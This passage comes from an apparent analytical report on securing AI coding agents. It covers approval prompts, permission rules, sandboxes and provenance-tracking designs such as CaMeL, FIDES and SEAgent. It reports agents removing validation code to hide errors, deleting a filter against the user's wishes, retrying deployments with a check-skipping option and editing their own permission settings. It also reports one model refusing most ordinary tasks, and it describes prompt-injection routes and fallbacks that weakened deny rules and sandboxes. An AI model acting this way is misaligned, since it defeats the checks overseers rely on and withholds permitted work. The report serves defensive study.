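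That makes splitting the workflow into jobs more valuable, provided that ordinary code checks what passes between them. OpenAI's labelling workflow already had two jobs, but the second accepted whatever labels the first produced. If code checks the answer against a fixed list of three labels, a misled model can do no worse through its answer than choose the wrong label. Cline's experience suggests that the jobs also must not share a cache. The job that reads strangers' text still holds the provider's key, so its agent should have no shell and no tool that can publish text.

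Checking who triggered the workflow keeps strangers from starting the agent. A workflow published by Pigweed, Google's collection of software for small devices, runs Claude only if the issue's author is an owner, member or collaborator of the project, so the agent no longer runs automatically for anyone else. A maintainer could instead approve each run. Isbarov and colleagues treat this as a different way of using the agent, because refusing a run blocks the attack but approving it exposes the agent again.

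The check also has to cover the person who wrote the text. When a maintainer asks Claude to look at a stranger's issue, a check on whoever triggered the run would let the stranger's text through. Pigweed's condition tests the issue's author instead. In August 2026, CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reported a related mismatch, in which the action's permission check and its cutoff for late comments relied on different events.

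Limiting what tokens can do reduces the damage when the other measures fail. Maintainers can give each job only the permissions it uses, and Daelman suggests restricting the network addresses from which a GitHub token works. Credentials for test releases should not be able to publish real ones. This may require a separate package name and publisher account, as adnanthekhan advised Cline. After a leak like Cline's, maintainers need to test that the old token no longer works.

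## Approval prompts and sandboxes loosened to keep agents running

In a GitHub workflow, the harm a stranger's words can cause depends largely on what the agent can do. The same is true on a programmer's own computer, where the harness limits the agent with approval prompts, permission rules and sandboxes. These controls slow or stop the agent, so users and vendors have reasons to loosen them even when every piece of text has the right role.

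### How a harness controls actions

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent starts with read-only permission. Before it edits a file, runs tests or executes most commands, the harness shows the user the proposed action. According to Anthropic, the user can refuse it, approve it once or allow it from then on.

The last choice creates a permission rule. An allow rule lets matching actions run without a prompt, an ask rule always brings up a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. Anthropic applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Programmers often chain several commands together, so the harness has to check every part. For a chain c₁, …, cₙ, the decision is roughly:

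1. Block the chain if any cᵢ matches a deny rule.
2. Otherwise, ask the user if any cᵢ matches an ask rule or has no allow rule.
3. Otherwise, run the chain.

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on file and network access, and those limits also apply to any program that a command starts. Claude Code notifies the user only when a command tries to exceed them.

Auto-approve modes remove most or all of the prompts. Claude Code's bypass mode, enabled with the command-line option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, turns them off. Developers often call such settings YOLO mode, for "you only live once". Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, which leaves approval decisions to an automatic reviewer called the classifier. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August.

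Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode decides whether to allow an action. The agent can immediately read files, edit files inside the project and do anything covered by a narrow allow rule. Other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool output. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result and looks for another approach.

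A subagent receives its task as a user message, so everything in the task would look authorised to a classifier monitoring only the subagent. The classifier therefore checks the task before the parent agent hands it over, while the task is still identifiable as the parent agent's own choice.

Each of these controls has a practical drawback. If an agent prompts for approval of each edit and command, a user can't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as background to some developers' use of bypass mode. Checking a long chain against many rules takes time. A sandbox needs new settings for each new capability, and it may depend on other software that isn't installed. In an unattended run, nobody can answer a prompt, so the run stops unless someone has approved the action in advance.

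### How often users loosen the rules

In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes writing more than 80 narrow allow rules for Claude Code and spending a week adjusting their syntax, but prompts kept appearing for chained commands. To stop them, the developer replaced the narrow rules with one broad allowance in April. The account now adds that a separate check on changing folders can also cause such prompts. As with the tool result that a developer relabelled for Gemini, the change stopped the problem without establishing its cause.

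Many users have done something similar. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of people using the command-line version in June 2026 had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent much the same freedom. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these two percentages are of all users or only those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

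UpGuard (2026), a security company, looked at the rules themselves. It collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files from public projects on GitHub and counted what each file allowed without a prompt:

| Action | Command | Share of files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for files | `find` | 29.0% |
| Delete files | `rm` | 22.2% |
| Send or fetch data over the network | `curl` | 21.3% |
| Upload code to a shared project | `git push` | 19.7% |
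| Run any Python program | `python` | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program | `node` | 14.4% |
| Start another shell | `bash` | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. Some of the commands can also do more than their names suggest. For example, `find` can delete the files it finds or run another program on them, so a user who meant to allow only searching may have allowed much more.

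The sample isn't representative, because programmers normally leave this file out of the code they publish and the survey covers only people who didn't. The survey also counts files, and one person may have several, with different rules in different projects. UpGuard's figures for Python and JavaScript don't contradict Anthropic's higher one, since Anthropic counts people rather than files and its data are about five months newer.

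When a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule, and UpGuard notes that the proposed rule may cover every use of a command. Some of the loosening therefore began as a suggestion from Claude Code. The survey measures only what agents were allowed to do, and UpGuard doesn't report that an agent misused any of these rules.

### The argument that prompts don't protect much

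Vendors say people stop reading approval prompts, which is a serious argument for removing them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. In March 2026, it reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate is, on its own, weak evidence that users don't read the prompts, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But people reject plans for many reasons, including preferring a different approach, so comparing the two rates doesn't settle whether users read the approval prompts.

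A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands:

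| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with approval fatigue. The early figure is more troubling, though, because most testers approved a dangerous command before repetition could have worn them down. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so programmers at work might do better.

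Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode. Kai, an engineer Anthropic interviewed for *Running auto mode in production*, writes all his code in auto mode but returns to manual approval for work that involves other teams. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more of the risky work.

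Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether automatic review also protects against prompt injection. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without a reviewer and 5.83% with one. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test shows little about what Claude's classifier adds. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

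The evidence supports replacing a prompt that nobody reads with a better check, but it doesn't support bypass mode, which has no check. Auto mode can also be worse than an attentive person. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, usually because it treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic says switching to auto mode is arguably a regression for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

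### Two fallbacks that weakened a check

Vendors loosen checks too, sometimes in fallback code that runs only when the normal check is unavailable or too slow. For example, the Code Interpreter Tool in CrewAI, a framework for building groups of agents that work together, ran a model's Python code in Docker, which isolates programs in containers. When Docker was unavailable, the tool switched to a weaker Python sandbox that blocked a list of modules. The list was incomplete, so code could escape the sandbox.

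CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes the flaw and CrewAI's response. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notified CrewAI in January and published its note on 30 March. The fallback let the tool keep working without Docker, but CrewAI's statements don't give this or any other reason for it.

CrewAI replied that it had documented the fallback and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. It also acknowledged that the switch happened without notifying users, so code could run with less isolation than they expected. Documentation is little help to users whose Docker service stops while an agent is working, because they don't know that the protection has changed.

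CrewAI first planned to extend the list of blocked modules, and considered adding clearer warnings and an option to fail closed (refuse to run when the proper check is unavailable). By 20 May it had removed the tool and advised developers to use external sandboxes. This removes the faulty fallback, but each developer must still decide what their agent should do when the external sandbox is down. For two related flaws, CERT/CC records that CrewAI added checks on file paths and web addresses, along with a setting that allows unsafe paths, so a developer whose integration breaks can turn that protection off.

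Claude Code had a fallback that weakened deny rules. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* cites an internal Anthropic ticket reporting that the interface froze while the harness checked every part of very long command chains. Anthropic's developers responded by limiting how many parts it would check. Beyond that limit, the harness prompted the user without applying the deny rules. A comment in the code called this a "safe default, we can't prove safety, so we prompt".

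The workaround has a documented purpose, and the comment's reasoning holds when the alternative is to run the command without asking. It fails when the user has written a deny rule, because that user has already refused. Adversa AI describes the rules as "silently bypassed", which is a little too strong because the user did see a prompt, as SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* also reports. The prompt stated that the command had too many parts to check, but it didn't mention the deny rule, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that few people would have examined the command.

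The harness could have stayed fast and still enforced the deny rules, because comparing each part with them takes little compute. The slow step is the fuller analysis that follows. Adversa AI recommended checking all the deny rules first and limiting only that analysis. It found that a newer parser in Anthropic's code already checked deny rules before falling back, but that public versions didn't use it.

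On 4 April, Adversa AI reported that Anthropic had apparently fixed the problem in version 2.1.90. The release notes, copied in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, don't confirm this. They list a fix to deny rules in a fallback under checks for PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, but Adversa AI had found the limit in the code for Bash, the usual shell on Linux.

### Agents that change their settings or remove checks

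An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that contains its own permission rules. Li and colleagues tested this in the auto-approve modes of their twelve agents. Ten could change their own configuration while running, and only Claude Code and Aider asked the user first. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the configuration includes which shell commands the agent may run, so an edit made in one auto-approved session can remove prompts from later sessions.

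The tests covered versions from early 2026. Claude Code's auto mode now has a rule against letting the agent modify its own permission settings, but other changes have loosened controls. According to a later Anthropic changelog, mods, which are add-ons that Claude can write, turn on without asking the user in auto and bypass modes. Their tool calls no longer trigger prompts, even if the user has written an ask rule. Deny rules still apply to mods, but hardly anyone in UpGuard's sample had written one.

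Agents also remove checks from the software they are working on. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 widely used coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as real safety failures during ordinary use. The paper labels 13 of the 547 "Evasive Repair", meaning the agent hid an error, warning or failing test instead of correcting the cause.

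In one of the 13 incidents, an agent dealt with a type error by commenting out the validation code that produced it and leaving a note to finish the work later. In another incident, which the researchers categorized differently, an agent deleted a filter for offensive usernames against the user's wishes because it mistook the filter for a policy violation.

The 13 cases are confirmed reports, and the examples are anecdotes. They can't show how often agents remove validation, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a report, and users who never noticed a missing check couldn't report it. The category also covers more than validation. Al Hasan and Biswas applied the label "Authorization Bypass" to a larger group of 100 incidents, in which agents got around access controls or other limits on what they could do.

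One example in Anthropic's internal log more closely resembles the integration workarounds that people make. After a deployment failed a preliminary check, the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Like the developer who replaced 80 rules, the agent took the quickest way past an obstacle, and it did so without explaining why the deployment had failed. Anthropic designed auto mode to block such retries.

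### Narrower rules, sandboxes and failing closed

Vendors have tried to make broad rules less dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped allow rules for `find` from approving its options to delete files or run other programs. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reports that since August, Claude Code has warned users at startup about some wildcard rules that match more than whoever wrote them may have intended. Auto mode suspends any rule it recognises as allowing arbitrary code, and restores the rule when the user returns to another mode.

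These changes protect people who never review their settings, but Anthropic concedes that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete. Narrow rules also cause more prompts, which is why the developer with 80 of them gave up. The makers of the code editor Cursor faced the same choice. Their *Agent Sandboxing* reports that broad allowlists gave agents more permissions than desired. Rather than write very detailed rules, they built a sandbox in which commands run automatically without network access.

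A good sandbox can improve both safety and convenience. Like policy systems outside the model, it applies the same limits regardless of what the model has read, and the user doesn't have to approve commands that stay within those limits. Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing, according to *claude code sandboxing*, an unofficial summary. At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would have 8. This would keep the user well short of the point where the testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands, but even fresh testers missed most of them. The larger benefit is probably that the sandbox contains a bad command whether or not anyone notices it.

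Tasks that need the network or the host computer require exceptions to the sandbox, and every exception weakens its isolation. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into this kind of containment, and reports that many of its most surprising security failures happened there.

By default, Claude Code keeps running when its sandbox is unavailable. Users can make it stop instead with a setting meant for organisations that require sandboxing, according to Claude Almanac, an unofficial copy of the documentation. The default lets people use Claude Code on machines that can't run the sandbox, but it leaves them relying on the other checks. Stopping is the better choice for anyone who loosened the approval prompts because they had a sandbox, since they would otherwise lose both protections at once.

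Failing closed is most disruptive in unattended runs, where a mistaken refusal can end hours of work. Auto mode reduces this disruption by letting the agent try another approach after a refusal, but an unattended run ends if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a run would reach twenty mistaken blocks only after about 5,000 calls, although three in a row could end it much sooner.

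## Designs that track where data came from

A sandbox that lets an agent send email can't distinguish an email the user requested from one prompted by instructions in a stranger's document. Several research designs can, because they record where each piece of data came from and use ordinary code to check that record before a tool runs. If the record is correct, the check works even when the model treats a stranger's text as the user's.

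### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It uses two models, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. The planning model chooses which tools to use and never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how these parts work together.

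Suppose a user asks an agent to email a contract to a client, whose address is in a notes file. The planning model might write this program:

```python
notes = read_file("notes.txt")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the client's email address", notes)
contract = read_file("contract.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

CaMeL then handles the request in five steps:

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before anything opens either file.
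2. The interpreter reads the notes and stores them in a variable. It tags the variable with its source and a list of who may read it. The planning model never sees the text.
3. The quarantined model finds an address in the notes. The interpreter stores the address with a tag showing that it came from them.
4. The interpreter loads the contract and tags it in the same way.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their tags. The policy allows or denies the call.

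An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a second email, because the program is already fixed. It could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, which only the policy can catch.

A policy could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. This would block a stranger's address, but it would also block the user's legitimate request, since the user wanted the address from the file. A better policy for this task would require the recipient to be on the list of people who may read the contract, but someone has to maintain that list. A CaMeL-style example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) instead uses a policy that requires the email's subject and body to be trusted but accepts an address taken from an untrusted message.

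In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that a tampered message in a simulated smart home changed who received access, even though CaMeL's plan stayed correct.

Tags also have to cover information that a program reveals through its choices. Suppose a program sends "yes" if a private contract mentions a discount and "no" otherwise. Neither word comes from the contract, so neither has a private tag, but the recipient learns whether the contract mentions a discount. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a computer-checked analysis, proves that tags stop a leak in a simple email task and warns that tags that ignore such choices aren't enough for every plan. Garby, Gordon and Sands found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of the dependencies these choices create.

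### CaMeL with newer models and several agents

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on five models in systems where a main agent delegates work to subagents. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and ran 949 attacks against each model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
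| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Few attacks succeeded against the two strongest models even without CaMeL. But the researchers chose the attacks in advance, so the zero success rate against GPT-5.5 doesn't show that it would resist an attacker who kept revising them. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack, which may have lowered the success rate of attacks against it.

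Every attack that got past CaMeL used the route that He and colleagues found in coding agents. The main agent put text from a tool result into a subagent's task, and the subagent's planning model treated the whole task as its user's request. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the system as a whole didn't keep track of where the text came from.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving subagents two inputs. The `message` input holds instructions, and the interpreter rejects anything in it that depends on a tool result. The `variables` input holds tagged data that the subagent's planning model can't read. In the contract example, the message would be "Send the attached document to the recipient provided", and the address would be a variable. No attack succeeded against this version.

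On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The fix for subagents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In some tasks, the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. In others, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the main agent's program continued without detecting the substitution.

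The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies because there were many to choose from and the choice would have affected the results. Their figures therefore measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Adding policies could block more attacks that alter data, but it could also block more legitimate tasks.

CaMeLoT checks the planning model's program before any tool runs, so a policy doesn't stop the agent halfway through a long task. If the program breaks a rule, the model receives an example of the violation and can try again. CaMeLoT can also check rules about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to resolve or escalate every security incident it opens.

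### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When a model or tool produces something new from *x* and *y*, the harness combines their labels:

- The result is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted.
- readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

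Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define two basic rules for tool calls:

- Consequential action: allow the call only if the context that led to it and all its arguments are trusted.
- Sending data: allow the call only if recipients ⊆ readers(data).

The first rule would block the contract email because the address came from an untrusted file. The second would allow it if the client may read the contract. Developers can require an action to pass both rules or only one of them. If passing one is enough, a user can deliberately send a document to someone new, but untrusted text can't cause the agent to do so. *Flowsh* (2026) applies the same two rules to a command shell for agents.

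FIDES also hides untrusted tool results in variables, but its planning model can open them. This lets the agent handle requests such as "do the tasks in this email", where the plan depends on the email's contents. Opening a variable makes the context untrusted, so the agent can no longer take consequential actions without approval.

The planning model can avoid this by asking the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A stranger can then influence only whether the answer is yes or no. The repaired GitHub workflow restricts answers in the same way, by accepting only one of three labels.

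Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either, so the rules provided the guarantee. Hiding text in variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under those rules. These are the success rates when nobody attacked:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
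| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. A stronger model reduced the loss: in the travel tasks, FIDES's completion rate rose from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with OpenAI's o1. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES needs extra model calls, which add delay and use more tokens. They give no figures for the overhead and hadn't optimised the design.

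The perfect security result depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A developer doesn't know which fields future attacks will use and could easily trust one that someone later exploits.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like the one above make these designs look less useful than they are. In those comparisons, a task counts as failed if FIDES would need a person's approval, but the unprotected agent can do everything without asking. In practice, many agents ask for approval before any consequential action.

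The researchers therefore counted how many approvals each agent would need. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals in total for the tasks it completed. Adding labels and checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with similar success rates. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, also gives the planning model the labels and rules, so the model can look for a plan that complies. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

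PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

Fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, but each endorsement covers more. The security results assume that a person would notice and stop an action an attacker had planted. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and an instruction hidden in a long email might be even harder to notice. Someone who endorsed that email would also be trusting the instruction.

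### Labels on tools instead of data

SEAgent, a design by Ji and colleagues, uses mandatory access control, an approach from operating systems in which programs can't change the central rules that govern what they may do. It labels each tool, agent and document store instead of each value. A tool's labels describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trusted or private.

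While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of how information has moved between tools and agents. Each rule describes a path through this graph. The main rule against prompt injection is, in simplified form:

```text
deny:  tool A → anything → tool B
if:    A returns unfiltered text from outside
and:   B writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity
```

Once an agent reads an unfiltered web page, this rule prevents it from doing anything sensitive for the rest of that request, even if the page didn't influence the decision. A second rule blocks email after the agent uses any tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. If the tool that read the contract had those labels, SEAgent would block the email even if the client was allowed to read the contract. Rules can also match a tool's arguments, so a developer could write a narrower rule.

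The three designs differ in what they label and how they handle untrusted text:

| Design | What has a label | What the planning model can do with untrusted text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | Each value | Pass it to tools without reading it |
| FIDES | Each message and value | Read it, but then lose consequential actions unless someone approves them |
| SEAgent | Each tool, agent and document store | Read it, but then lose any action that a rule forbids on that path |

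SEAgent blocked all attacks on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark. On separate tests of ordinary tasks, it matched the success rate of an unprotected agent. In tests with several agents, it raised the success rate by up to 10.7% and used over 38% fewer tokens, with similar delay. It probably uses fewer tokens because its memory system clears the context after each request and restores only the entries relevant to the next one. It also restores each entry's place in the graph, so a recalled tool result keeps its source, which most of the memory systems and summaries discussed earlier lose.

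SEAgent's result on ordinary tasks is much better than those of CaMeL and FIDES, but the benchmarks differ, so this doesn't show that SEAgent loses less performance on the same tasks.

### Giving agents fewer tools and narrower skills

A developer can also limit the damage without tracking data, by giving the agent only the abilities a task needs. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle of least privilege to skills. It gives the example of a skill that charts a user's working hours but also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect details about the user's computer.

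SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, then generates requests that a user might make. For each suspicious action, it checks whether the request authorised the action and reruns the skill with that action removed. If the request didn't authorise the action, or the task succeeds without it, SkillScope counts the action as excessive for that request. It then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only for requests that need it.

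On 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope identified the excessive ones with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94.5%. It then confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, nearly one in ten. Rewriting skills cut the number of excessive actions that ran by 88.6%, and every legitimate task in the test still succeeded. Some excessive actions still ran, so a rewritten skill still needs an enforcement layer.

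Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a product from their company, Skilder, that limits which tools an agent can call. The agent starts with a list of roles, such as first-line support or billing. It must learn a role before it can use that role's tools, and a server rejects calls to any other tools. At the start of a session, the operator decides which roles the agent may learn.

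In one test, a user with access only to first-line support tried to persuade the agent to delete other people's accounts. The agent behaved safely in all 60 trials with Skilder, compared with 58.3% of trials when every tool was available from the start. A group of specialist agents also behaved safely in every trial when the operator removed the administrator agent from the list, so the benefit came from withholding the tools and doesn't require Skilder's design.

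These tests used a simulation of Skilder's authorisation layer with invented data. No forbidden call ran in any of the 13 scenarios, but Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3 often failed to complete the steps for learning a role. Skilder delivers each role's instructions as a tool result. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a company's policies delivered this way would have no authority over the model unless a higher-level message told the model to follow them. The server can still enforce a refund limit, but not a policy on how to treat customers.

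Neither measure records where text came from. If a support agent needs to issue refunds, a misleading message could still lead it to issue one within the limit.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft released FIDES to other developers on 20 May 2026 as an experimental option in Agent Framework, its library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains how to turn on FIDES but does not report how many agents use it.

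The accompanying example is an agent that reads GitHub issues, writes files and posts comments. According to the introduction, FIDES blocks comments while any untrusted text is in the context. In the detailed walkthrough, FIDES instead blocks the comment because the context contains private data. The walkthrough's rule would let a stranger influence a public comment as long as the agent had read nothing private, so a developer who copies the example needs to test which rule applies.

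Microsoft advises against using FIDES when all inputs come from one trusted source and all outputs go to one trusted destination, or when the agent has no privileged tools. It also suggests adding FIDES to a prototype later if labelling would slow development. Waiting is reasonable for an experiment with harmless tools, but several faults described earlier began in example code that developers copied into working applications.

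There is little evidence on how such designs perform in everyday use. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering. Twelve of them proposed defences, and only two concerned operations. The review found the research weak on controls for deployed agents and on ways to withdraw an agent's permissions.

### Labels and rules under pressure to keep an agent working

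These designs would prevent some of the integration faults described earlier. FIDES keeps its labels in the harness, so a provider that rejects the `tool` role can't remove them. If a developer relabelled a tool result as a user message to clear an error, the model might obey instructions in it, but the policy check would still treat the result as untrusted.

These designs work only if the harness labels data before changing its role. Costa and colleagues normally treat user messages as trusted. If a scheduled task contains text from a web page and the harness labels the task only when it returns as a user message, the harness will mark that text as trusted. CaMeL has the same weakness, since its planning model accepts whatever arrives as the user's request. A context manifest would help developers find every source they need to label.

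Third-party tools are harder to cover. In Microsoft's version, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. If a developer connects a new search tool and forgets the label, the agent works normally but treats web pages as trusted. Microsoft is considering a stricter default, which would expose the missing label because the agent would start refusing actions. CaMeL needs a description of each tool's output format so that the planning model can write code for a result it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their benchmarks. For SEAgent, Ji and colleagues had a language model suggest labels and people check them.

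Someone also has to write the policies. Hardly any of the permission files in UpGuard's survey contained a deny rule, so few users are likely to write rules about where data came from. General rules supplied with the framework, like those Costa and colleagues used, are more realistic. SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, which keeps new tools working but leaves them unprotected until someone writes a rule.

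Overly strict rules would probably create the greatest pressure to work around these designs. Microsoft acknowledges that once FIDES reads an untrusted issue, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the text. An agent that reads web pages all day could ask for approval before nearly every important action. The easiest way to stop these requests would be to label the web tool as trusted, which would remove the protection from every page it reads. SEAgent offers a narrower exception. When a rule requires approval, the user can choose to always allow that exact path, and this exception takes priority over other rules. But the path may still cover many different documents and recipients.

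Exceptions do less damage if they apply to one document or one action and expire at the end of the task. PRUDENTIA's endorsement of a single email is closer to this than permanently changing a tool's label would be. Its planning model also looks for a plan that needs no exception, which removes some of the reasons to loosen the rules.
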